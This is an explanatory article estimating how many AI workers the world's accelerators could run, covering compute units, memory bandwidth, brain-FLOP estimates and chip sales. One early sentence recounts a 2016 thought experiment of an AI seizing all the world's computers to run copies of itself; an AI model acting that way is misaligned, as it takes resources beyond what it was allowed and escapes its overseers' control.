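# Is there enough compute to deploy AI everywhere? Brain estimates, the world's AI chips, and who gets served first

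## The question and the units it is measured in

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers. It produces an answer only when a computer chip multiplies and adds those numbers. People in the field call the capacity to do this arithmetic "compute". Factories can make only so many suitable chips a year, and each chip can handle only so many requests at a time, so the world can do only a limited amount of AI work at any given date.

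If AI could do most jobs tomorrow, how many of them could the existing chips do at once? An economy where the chips could do one job in a thousand would look very different from one where they could do every office job on Earth.

The comparison goes back at least to *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI. Grace imagined an AI seizing all the world's computers to run copies of itself. At the median estimate of the brain's computing power, that hardware would have run only a hundred to a thousand human-like minds, and on the most generous assumptions fewer than a hundred million.

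Recent estimates are much larger. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of work at the research organisation Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) consider the chips that factories could produce from 2025 through 2027. Running the most capable models day and night, those chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The difference from 2016 comes partly from more hardware and partly from a change of method. Grace measured a mind by the computation in a brain, while Li and Bye count running sessions of actual models.

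### Chips, capability and adoption

Discussions of "AI workers" often conflate three separate limits. Chips limit how many copies of a model can run at once, capability limits which tasks those copies can do, and adoption limits how fast firms put them to use.

A headcount of AI workers measures only the capacity of the chips. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from late 2025, estimated that OpenAI's hardware was equivalent to about 7 million workers (with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million), but only on tasks that the models of the day could already do. People could do many other tasks that those models could not do with any amount of compute.

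Adoption can lag even where the capability exists. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared people in the jobs most open to automation, such as data entry and bookkeeping, with people in safer ones. The first group used AI for three times as much of the work AI was suited to, but still for only a fraction of what it could in theory do. Alex Martin-Richmond, a labour economist at OpenAI, described this gap to IT Brief Australia as a "capability overhang". OpenAI sells the tools and benefits if people believe customers could use more of them, but firms are unlikely to have already found every use for products that change every few months. If adoption stays slow, chips can sit idle even when there are few of them, and Li and Bye name demand as the main uncertainty in their forecast.

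The limits also affect one another. A model often does better on a hard problem when it writes out a long chain of reasoning first, but that takes more compute. The same chips can therefore run fewer AI workers on hard tasks than on easy ones.

### Counting arithmetic

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication by a computer. The computation a task requires is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, much as water is measured in litres and its flow in litres per second. (Older texts, including Grace's, use FLOPS for the rate.) Because the numbers are large, researchers write them as powers of ten. 10^15 is a million billion, and an "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten.

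An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, or graphics processing units, named for their original purpose. Others include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI's sales database covers these five designers but leaves out gaming cards and the chips in self-driving cars. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the database's methods.

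Since these chips differ greatly in power, a plain count of them means little. You et al. convert each one into H100 equivalents (H100e), based on its peak number of 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the years just after ChatGPT's release, peaks at about 2×10^15. Google's old TPU v3, at 1.23×10^14, counts as 0.06 H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100e.

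"8-bit" refers to numerical precision, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Fewer digits make each number less exact but leave less data to store and move, and as a rule of thumb, halving the digits doubles the speed. Developers train most models in a 16-bit format called BF16, according to the *AI Inference Glossary* from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. When they run a finished model, they often round its numbers to 8 or 4 bits. This matters for the headcounts because the H100e stays fixed at 8 bits. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's newer B200 chip at 9×10^15 operations per second at 4 bits. That is four and a half times the H100's 8-bit rate, but the B200's rating in H100e is only about half that.

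### Training, inference and tokens

Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. Inference runs the finished model on new input. Only inference performs the tasks an AI worker would do, so a count of AI workers excludes chips used for training or research experiments unless their owners reassign them to inference.

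Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token, which in many models is only some of them. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-5, its leading model in late 2025, but Epoch AI guessed that it has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, which implies 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token. Long documents take extra compute because the model also relates each new token to all the text before it.

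At the middle of that range, 3×10^11 FLOP per token, a 500-word page of about 670 tokens needs about 2×10^14 FLOP. An H100 running at its peak rate would do this in a tenth of a second, but in practice the page takes far more chip time.

### Utilisation and memory bandwidth

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a real workload achieves. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for inference. These figures are low mainly because inference is limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data from its memory to its arithmetic circuits.

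An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes per second from it. Suppose it holds a model with 70 billion parameters, all active, at 8 bits (one byte) each. To generate one token, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes, which takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token, 1.4×10^11 FLOP, takes 0.07 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

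The remedy is batching, or handling many users' requests together so that one reading of the weights serves them all. On the figures above, it would take about 300 simultaneous users to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. But each conversation also needs its own memory, called the "KV cache", which holds intermediate results for the text so far. The chip must read this cache again for every new token. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the cache for Kimi K2.6, a large open model from China, at about 265 megabytes for a conversation of 8,500 tokens. The 10 gigabytes left over on the H100 can therefore hold about 36 such conversations, which gives a utilisation of roughly a tenth, well inside Epoch AI's range. Companies make more room by spreading one model over many linked chips, 72 of them in Nvidia's current racks. But the cache grows with the length of the text, and an agent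 working through 128,000 tokens of code needs about fifteen times as much cache as the 8,500-token conversation.

When a chip reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens in parallel, so each reading of the weights serves many tokens and arithmetic limits the speed. Bandwidth becomes the limit when the chip writes the answer, because it produces one token at a time. In Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6, this held for every batch size. Epoch fitted the model to 111 timed runs of the preceding version of Kimi and found that real systems reached about 65% of peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the bottleneck, and 30% of peak bandwidth when bandwidth was.

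The H100e measures only arithmetic, so it is an imperfect guide to how much work a set of chips can do. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that memory may hold back a chip with impressive advertised FLOPS. The size of the error also depends on the job, because AI agents vary widely in how much bandwidth and memory they need for each unit of arithmetic (*Heterogeneous Computing*, 2026). In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for memory and for communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). By that index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). An estimate that applies an old utilisation figure to newer chips will probably count too few workers.

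The industry also uses "utilisation" to mean "billable utilisation", the share of serving capacity that paying customers fill. A chip can use only a tenth of its arithmetic capacity even when fully booked, and it uses none when it has no customers, as may happen at three in the morning. A headcount based on the work chips actually do, rather than the work they could do, has to allow for both kinds of utilisation.

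### The formula

With these units the calculation fits on one line:

**number of workers = (compute stock × share used for inference × utilisation) ÷ compute needed per worker**

Researchers estimate the compute stock by dividing the chip companies' revenue by estimated prices and converting the result into H100e. The share used for inference comes from press reports and estimates of how individual companies divide their chips, such as Epoch AI's 44% for OpenAI in 2025. Utilisation comes from how fast known models run on known hardware. The compute needed per worker is by far the least certain of the four. It comes either from estimates of how much computation a brain does or from the number of tokens a model uses on a task that takes a person a known time.

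The other inputs have fairly narrow bounds compared with the brain estimates that Grace collected, which were twelve orders of magnitude apart. An estimate by You and colleagues of Nvidia's Blackwell chip sales was about 15% below the number that the company's chief executive disclosed. (Some of the chips sold are not yet running, which adds an error in the other direction.) The inference share is estimated at 44% and cannot exceed 100%, so correcting an underestimate could raise the answer by a factor of 2.3 at most. Epoch AI's range for utilisation spans a factor of six.

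OpenAI's chips in late 2025 make a convenient example. Epoch AI put the company's total at 1.1 million H100e.

- 1.1 million H100e × 44% for inference ≈ 480,000 H100e
- 480,000 × 2×10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 10^21 FLOP/s at peak
- 10^21 FLOP/s × 12% utilisation ≈ 1.2×10^20 FLOP/s in use

If one worker needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a common estimate for the brain, these chips could run about 120,000 workers. Epoch AI rounds slightly differently and gets 100,000. But it prefers to measure a worker in tokens, which gives the 7 million workers mentioned earlier for the same chips, about sixty times the 120,000 figure.

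Part of that gap comes from counting different hours. The brain figure assumes a mind running 24 hours a day, while the token figure assumes an eight-hour workday, so a chip running continuously completes three workdays every 24 hours. Over a week the factor rises to 4.2, because 168 hours contain 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours. Li and Bye use this weekly factor to convert 1.9 billion agents running a cheaper model continuously into the working hours of 8 billion full-time staff. Any headcount therefore needs to specify whether it counts minds running at one moment or full-time jobs.

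The two estimates for OpenAI still differ by a factor of about twenty after correcting for the eight-hour day. Both use the same chips, so nearly all of the difference comes from the formula's denominator, the amount of computation counted as equivalent to one person.

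## How much computation matches a human brain

The brain is the only known system that can do every kind of human mental work, so it is a natural reference for estimating how much computation that work requires. Brain cells do not do floating-point arithmetic, so their activity has to be converted into FLOP/s. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down a fibre to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to spike.

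Later forecasts often use the estimates in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Both estimates assume that somebody has found the right software, which may be very hard.

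An amount of computation that is enough to match a human brain may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when only one such bridge exists. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, an engineer knows that 100,000 are enough for a new one, but not how few a better design would need.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Of the four methods in the report, Carlsmith put the most weight on modelling the brain's own mechanisms. A model of every molecule would take an enormous amount of computation. But whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a program that reproduced the signals could leave out most of the chemistry. The largest part of the calculation is a product of three numbers:

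- About 10^11 neurons, with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, make 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second.
- Each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model, which makes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The middle of each range, in powers of ten, gives 3×10^14 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP ≈ 10^15 FLOP/s.

Neurons spike less often than many earlier writers assumed. Some used 100 spikes per second, a rate neurons can reach in bursts. Carlsmith estimated the rate mainly from the brain's energy supply. Lennie calculated in 2003 that this supply can sustain an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second for each neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. At 1.8 per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrode recordings probably overstate the rate, because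 they tend to pick up the most active cells.

The assumed firing rate explains some of the highest recent estimates. For instance, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain at 8.6×10^16 to 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the fastest a neuron could fire given its recovery time. Using an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second instead gives roughly 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

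The low figure of one FLOP per arrival assumes that the program handles each spike with a single addition, of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, because published estimates of how finely the brain distinguishes synapse strengths and voltages range from a fraction of a bit to about 7 bits. The H100e is also based on 8-bit precision. The high figure of 100 FLOP allows for complications, such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate included 40 FLOP for that.

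*More than MACs* (2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second for each watt. At the brain's 20 watts, that comes to 7×10^13 to 7×10^14 operations per second, which is inside the range for spike arrivals. Both estimates start from a spike rate and a synapse count, so their agreement is only a partial check.

### Firing, learning and other signals

A neuron also has to "decide" when to fire. There are thousands of synapses for every neuron, so this step might seem negligible. But a program may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, while a synapse needs attention only when a spike arrives. The cost then depends on how elaborate a model of the neuron has to be. Carlsmith scaled several models up to 10^11 neurons:

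| Model of one neuron | Arithmetic per neuron | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold-like function, as in artificial neural networks | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13 FLOP every millisecond | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with equations for the flow of ions | 120 FLOP every 0.1 millisecond | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Seven-layer artificial network that imitates one detailed neuron | about 2×10^7 FLOP every millisecond | 2×10^21 FLOP/s |

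Carlsmith treated Izhikevich's model as a reasonable default and considered Hodgkin–Huxley more complex than necessary. Simple models have had some success at predicting when neurons fire. In one test, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed simulated neuron. But many such tests used simulations or cells in a dish. Nobody knows how accurate the predictions have to be, because the task a given neuron performs is unknown in most of the brain.

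Learning is one of the largest uncertainties in the method, but Carlsmith included it in his estimate of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike arrival. He did so because the usual way of training an artificial network takes about as much computation again as running it, several experts favoured figures in that range, and many of the physical changes involved in learning are slow. The brain's other signals are mostly slow or imprecise too. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide, a chemical that drifts to whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but on one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

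### Comparing brain regions with algorithms

The functional method starts with a task that both a brain region and a computer can do. It takes the amount of computation the computer uses for that task and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives the numbers in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020).

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate the brain's computation. He estimated that reproducing the retina's detection of edges and motion would take 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. But the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changing light. Neural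 networks that predict its output more fully need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

For the visual cortex, Carlsmith started with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the classifier would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. Carlsmith multiplied this by 100 because the classifier falls short of human vision, giving 10^12 FLOP/s. If sorting pictures into categories takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, it takes between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's, which puts the whole brain at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses for the same inputs give 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith described these guesses as "very made-up".

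Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), made similar comparisons with systems for image recognition, speech recognition and translation. Drexler concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Carlsmith gives the same figure, but Drexler treats it as an upper limit. The comparisons depend on the software doing the same job as the brain tissue. A program that labels photographs may not be able to do everything the visual cortex does while a person crosses a road.

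### Physical limits and communication

Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, gives a rough upper limit. That minimum is about 3×10^-21 joules at body temperature, so a machine running on the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second. An 8-bit operation erases several bits, so an ideal computer using the same power could do about 10^21 ordinary 8-bit FLOP/s. With the multiplication circuits in today's chips, the limit falls to about 10^19.

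The limit applies to standard computer arithmetic, and the brain may work differently. In theory, a machine can do long computations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thought it unlikely that matching the brain takes more computation than the limit, partly because several experts were confident that the brain operates far below it. This is one reason he judged it unlikely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

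The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. It produced two conflicting answers, and Carlsmith had checked neither. One came from Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, who judged that the brain's communication capacity was no better than that of a V100, an Nvidia chip that performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. If computation is proportional to communication capacity, matching the brain would take 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

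AI Impacts used a benchmark that measures how quickly a supercomputer follows links through a network. The group counted each spike at a synapse as following one link, and estimated that the brain follows 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 links per second. Eight supercomputers had roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link per second, and at that ratio the brain would have about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. But designers chose that ratio to suit supercomputer workloads, and there is little reason to expect the brain to share it.

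### Copying a brain or matching its work

Some well-known figures are far higher because they answer a different question. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated what it would take to copy a human brain into a computer. AI Impacts lists their results for the three levels of detail that participants at a workshop found most plausible:

- 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons
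- 10^22 FLOP/s for a model of the neurons' detailed electrical behaviour
- 10^25 FLOP/s for a model that also follows the chemicals of the cells' metabolism

Modelling the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that reproduces a brain's internal workings at some chosen level of detail, and calls a model that only produces the same outputs a "simulation". For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would have the memory or report that it was missing.

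For most paid work, only the outputs matter, and copying the internal workings can waste a lot of computation. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing it exactly on a PC took a processor running at about 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster. Less exact emulators ran the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Part of the gap between Carlsmith's 10^15 and the lowest of the three emulation figures comes from how the operations are counted. Sandberg and Bostrom's approach updates every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike arrives. With 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second, this requires 10^19 FLOP/s. (The published figure is 10^18, an inconsistency that Carlsmith points out.) Counting operations only when a spike arrives lowers the estimate by a factor of at least a thousand. Zanichelli and colleagues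 also found that computing only when spikes occur would cut the arithmetic by several orders of magnitude, although the reduction is smaller in dense, busy networks and most current software does not support the technique.

### The case for 10^14

The same inputs can also support the view that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough. The upper estimate of 10^15 synapses assumes that every neuron has the thousands of synapses found on large cells in the cortex. Many neurons have far fewer, so 10^14 is the better guess. If the average spike rate is closer to 0.1 than 1 per second, a brain handles between 10^13 and 10^14 spike arrivals each second. Each arrival may need no more than one FLOP, because much of a neuron's processing of its inputs may be simple logic, such as firing when either of two groups of synapses is active.

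That already gives 10^14 or less for a program that imitates the brain neuron by neuron. A programmer who understood the brain's method could write it directly for the chip, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers without simulating the transistors of a pocket calculator. This might reduce the computation by another factor of 100, which the 10^14 figure does not include.

The factor of 100 is a guess, and nobody has written the program. The estimate is also most open to challenge on learning. If each synapse contains about ten chemical quantities that change a hundred times a second, whether or not the neurons spike, a faithful model needs 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses. But the brain may use most of this chemistry to do something a chip could do with far less computation. Nobody can settle this without knowing how the brain learns.

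### Hidden computation inside neurons

A single neuron might do much more than add up its inputs. The best evidence is the seven-layer network in the table above, from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. Only a large network, which needed about 2×10^10 FLOP/s, succeeded. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The difficulty therefore seems to come from that receptor, which makes the neuron's branches, or dendrites, respond to combinations of inputs in complicated ways. At 2×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, 10^11 neurons would need 2×10^21 FLOP/s.

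Carlsmith gave several reasons not to take this as the brain's requirement. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought that a smaller network could probably do the job, and they required a precision that the brain may not use. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system usefully performs. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't be used as a computer. The study proposed a more informative test, which is to teach a single living neuron a task thought to need a network of that size, such as recognising handwritten digits.

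The shape of a neuron may also limit how much computation its branches add. Suppose a simple neuron sums 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold-like function. At 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the function, that takes 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead grouped on ten branches, each with its own function, and the cell body sums the results and applies a final function, the total rises only to 1,120. Because a tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, even the extreme case needs only about eleven times as much computation as the simple neuron. But this comparison is per time step. If a program has to recompute every branch each millisecond, while the estimate for synapses counts only spikes, the branches could still raise the total a hundredfold or more.

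Direct evidence is scarce. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but at the time of Carlsmith's report they still had no model that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models built on the wiring diagram reproduced specific worm behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduced the known dynamics of some circuits. It was still unclear which biological details a faithful copy needs. A validated model of a small brain could narrow the range of estimates more than further calculations about the human brain, because researchers could remove details one at a time and see when the behaviour broke down.

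### Memory may matter more than arithmetic

If each of 10^14 synapses takes one byte, a brain model needs 100 terabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill 1,250 of them, although a single H100 could supply 10^15 FLOP/s at half its peak speed. Storing the synapse strengths in Eugene Izhikevich's very large brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes. There was nowhere to store the simulated anatomy, so the program had to regenerate it at every time step.

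Zanichelli and colleagues likewise name memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. Memory has also improved more slowly than processing power. El Capitan, a current American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

The brain probably holds much less information than its synapse count implies. A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate only about 10 gigabytes. The visual cortex also has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. But the spare capacity may help people learn from few examples, in which case a compressed copy of the brain would be a worse learner.

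Batching also reduces the hardware needed for AI workers, because a thousand copies of one model, unlike a thousand brains, can share a single set of weights. The saving would shrink if each copy had to learn on the job and keep its own altered weights.

### What the figure leaves out about software

Even a perfect measurement of the brain would not show how much computation an AI system needs for the same work. Engineers might find a method that uses far less than the brain, or be stuck for decades with methods that use far more. Carlsmith leaned towards the first possibility, arguing that evolution had to work within tight limits on energy, space and materials and could never redesign the brain from scratch. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, instead raises Carlsmith's figure by 10 to 100 times for the hardest tasks because the brain is so efficient. Its estimate is 10^24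 FLOP a year, or about 3×10^16 FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of a factor of 100 in each direction.

Other recent work has not changed the estimate much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) discusses how poorly the noisy behaviour of neurons translates into arithmetic, then adopts Carlsmith's figure of 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, from a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and treats it as a convenient unit rather than a claim that this much computation would reproduce a mind. Agreement among such papers is weak evidence because they draw on the same few reviews.

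Language models are a more direct test, because they already do some of the work people do. The middle of Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5 is 3×10^11 FLOP per token. At the pace of speech, about three tokens a second, a model of that size uses roughly 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's central figure. The model does not do everything a brain does in that second, and on a hard problem it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning where a person would pause to think. Researchers can measure how many tokens a job takes, but not the brain's FLOP/s.

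## How many AI accelerators exist and who uses them

By the end of September 2026, chip companies had sold AI accelerators with a combined computing power of roughly 42 million H100e. Because new chips take time to install, probably only 26 to 33 million H100e were running.

The newest quarterly figure is for Google's TPUs. Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026). They amounted to 2 million H100e, twice the previous quarter's total, because Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips and the mix shifted to more powerful ones.

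The total for all designers is an extrapolation from the end of 2025. By then the companies had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 4.5 million of that came in the last quarter, since Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's sales for the quarter at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is 26% a quarter. If that pace continued:

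- January to March 2026: 5.7 million H100e
- April to June: 7.1 million
- July to September: 9.0 million
- Total: 20 + 5.7 + 7.1 + 9.0 ≈ 42 million

Multiplying sales up to the end of September 2025, about 16 million H100e, by the 2.6-fold yearly growth in 8-bit compute that Li found gives the same answer, about 42 million. Both calculations use Epoch AI's sales data, so any error in it would affect both.

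### Working backwards from revenue

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, but Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI takes the revenue from data-centre computing products, removes 1% to 5% for software and cloud services, and splits the rest among chip models according to what Nvidia tells its investors. It then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price to estimate the number of chips sold.

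In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its new Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's central estimate of the price of a B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time, is $37,000.

- $11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 300,000 chips
- 300,000 chips × 2.5 H100e each ≈ 750,000 H100e

The price is the least certain part of this estimate because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers, and large customers negotiate discounts. Epoch AI's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip implies a total of 260,000 to 330,000 chips.

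An overcount of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, partly offsets the 15% shortfall in Epoch AI's Blackwell count. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips outside China, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the number at 4 million in late 2025. The model may therefore have assigned some of the revenue to the wrong generation. Its total for the two generations, measured in H100e, is only about 7% below Huang's.

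The evidence for other designers is thinner. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's chips by dividing the company's estimated payments to Broadcom by a chip price based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. For Cambricon, a Chinese designer, it uses the company's annual report.

The count of Amazon's chips is the least certain. In late January 2026, Epoch AI's database listed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips shipped in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI was relatively confident that the true number was above 2 million. Amazon later disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026. Some of the other chips may have been waiting for installation, but Epoch AI now relies mainly on Amazon's disclosure. The difference of 1.1 million chips is equivalent to about 0.7 million H100e, or 4% of the world total.

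Most of the 90% intervals for individual chips and quarters span a factor of about two, according to Epoch AI. The total is probably more accurate, because Nvidia accounts for over 60% of it and the data on Nvidia's chips is the best.

The January database lists about 20 million individual chips. This is close to the number of H100e only by coincidence, since the chips range from an old Google model worth 0.07 H100e to Nvidia Blackwells worth 2.5. Nvidia made slightly under half of the chips.

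### Chips sold and chips running

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that Epoch AI put the total at more than 15 million H100e when it launched the database on 8 January 2026. Nvidia's accounts at that point covered only the period to late October 2025. The later figure of 20 million includes the rest of the year.

Some of those 20 million were still in boxes or half-built data centres. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers to a server manufacturer, well before the chip reaches a data centre. Epoch AI therefore considered delays of one and two quarters between sale and use. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if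 it was two. The same delays give the range of 26 to 33 million for September 2026.

These totals all include chips that have worn out or been scrapped. AI chips probably last three to six years. The exact lifetime is disputed, but it makes little difference so far. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e in the January database, and scrapping all of them would have reduced the stock at the end of 2025 by only 8%.

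### Reconciling the growth rates

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. The first is 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1), or doubling every seven months. The second, from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), is 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Epoch AI presents the first rate as growth in total capacity, but it fitted both rates to the amount sold each quarter. The rates differ because they start from different dates. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, quarterly sales grew about sixfold. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages about 3.3-fold a year (the cube root of 6 × 2.5 × 2.5).

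The stock tripled in 2025, then grew 2.6-fold the following year by Li's figure. Its growth slows later than sales growth does. The companies had sold only about 7 million H100e in total by the end of 2024 and sold another 13 million in 2025, so the stock tripled even though sales growth had passed its peak. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

A forecast should therefore assume that the stock grows 2.5 times a year rather than 3.3. Over three years, the stock would grow 16-fold at the lower rate and 36-fold at the higher one. Even 2.5 may be too high, since there are some signs of a further slowdown. Epoch AI found that these signs were not statistically significant, and they may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

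### What limits production

A modern AI accelerator does its arithmetic on logic dies, pieces of silicon that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes in its most advanced factories. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the dies hold the model's weights and feed them to the arithmetic circuits. TSMC joins the dies and memory using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS. According to Epoch AI, logic dies, HBM and CoWoS packaging have all been in tight supply since 2023.

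Packaging and memory were the scarcest inputs to AI chips in 2025. In March 2026, Epoch AI reported that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon had used over 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. These companies can get more logic by outbidding other customers, but as a group they can get more packaging and memory only if suppliers build more factories.

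That option will become less useful as AI chips take up a larger share of advanced factories' capacity. Nvidia is also moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process with Rubin, and in *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025.

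Finished chips also need electricity. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, November 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency found power production and distribution were barely keeping up with AI data centres. The article calls power grids, rather than chips, the real bottleneck.

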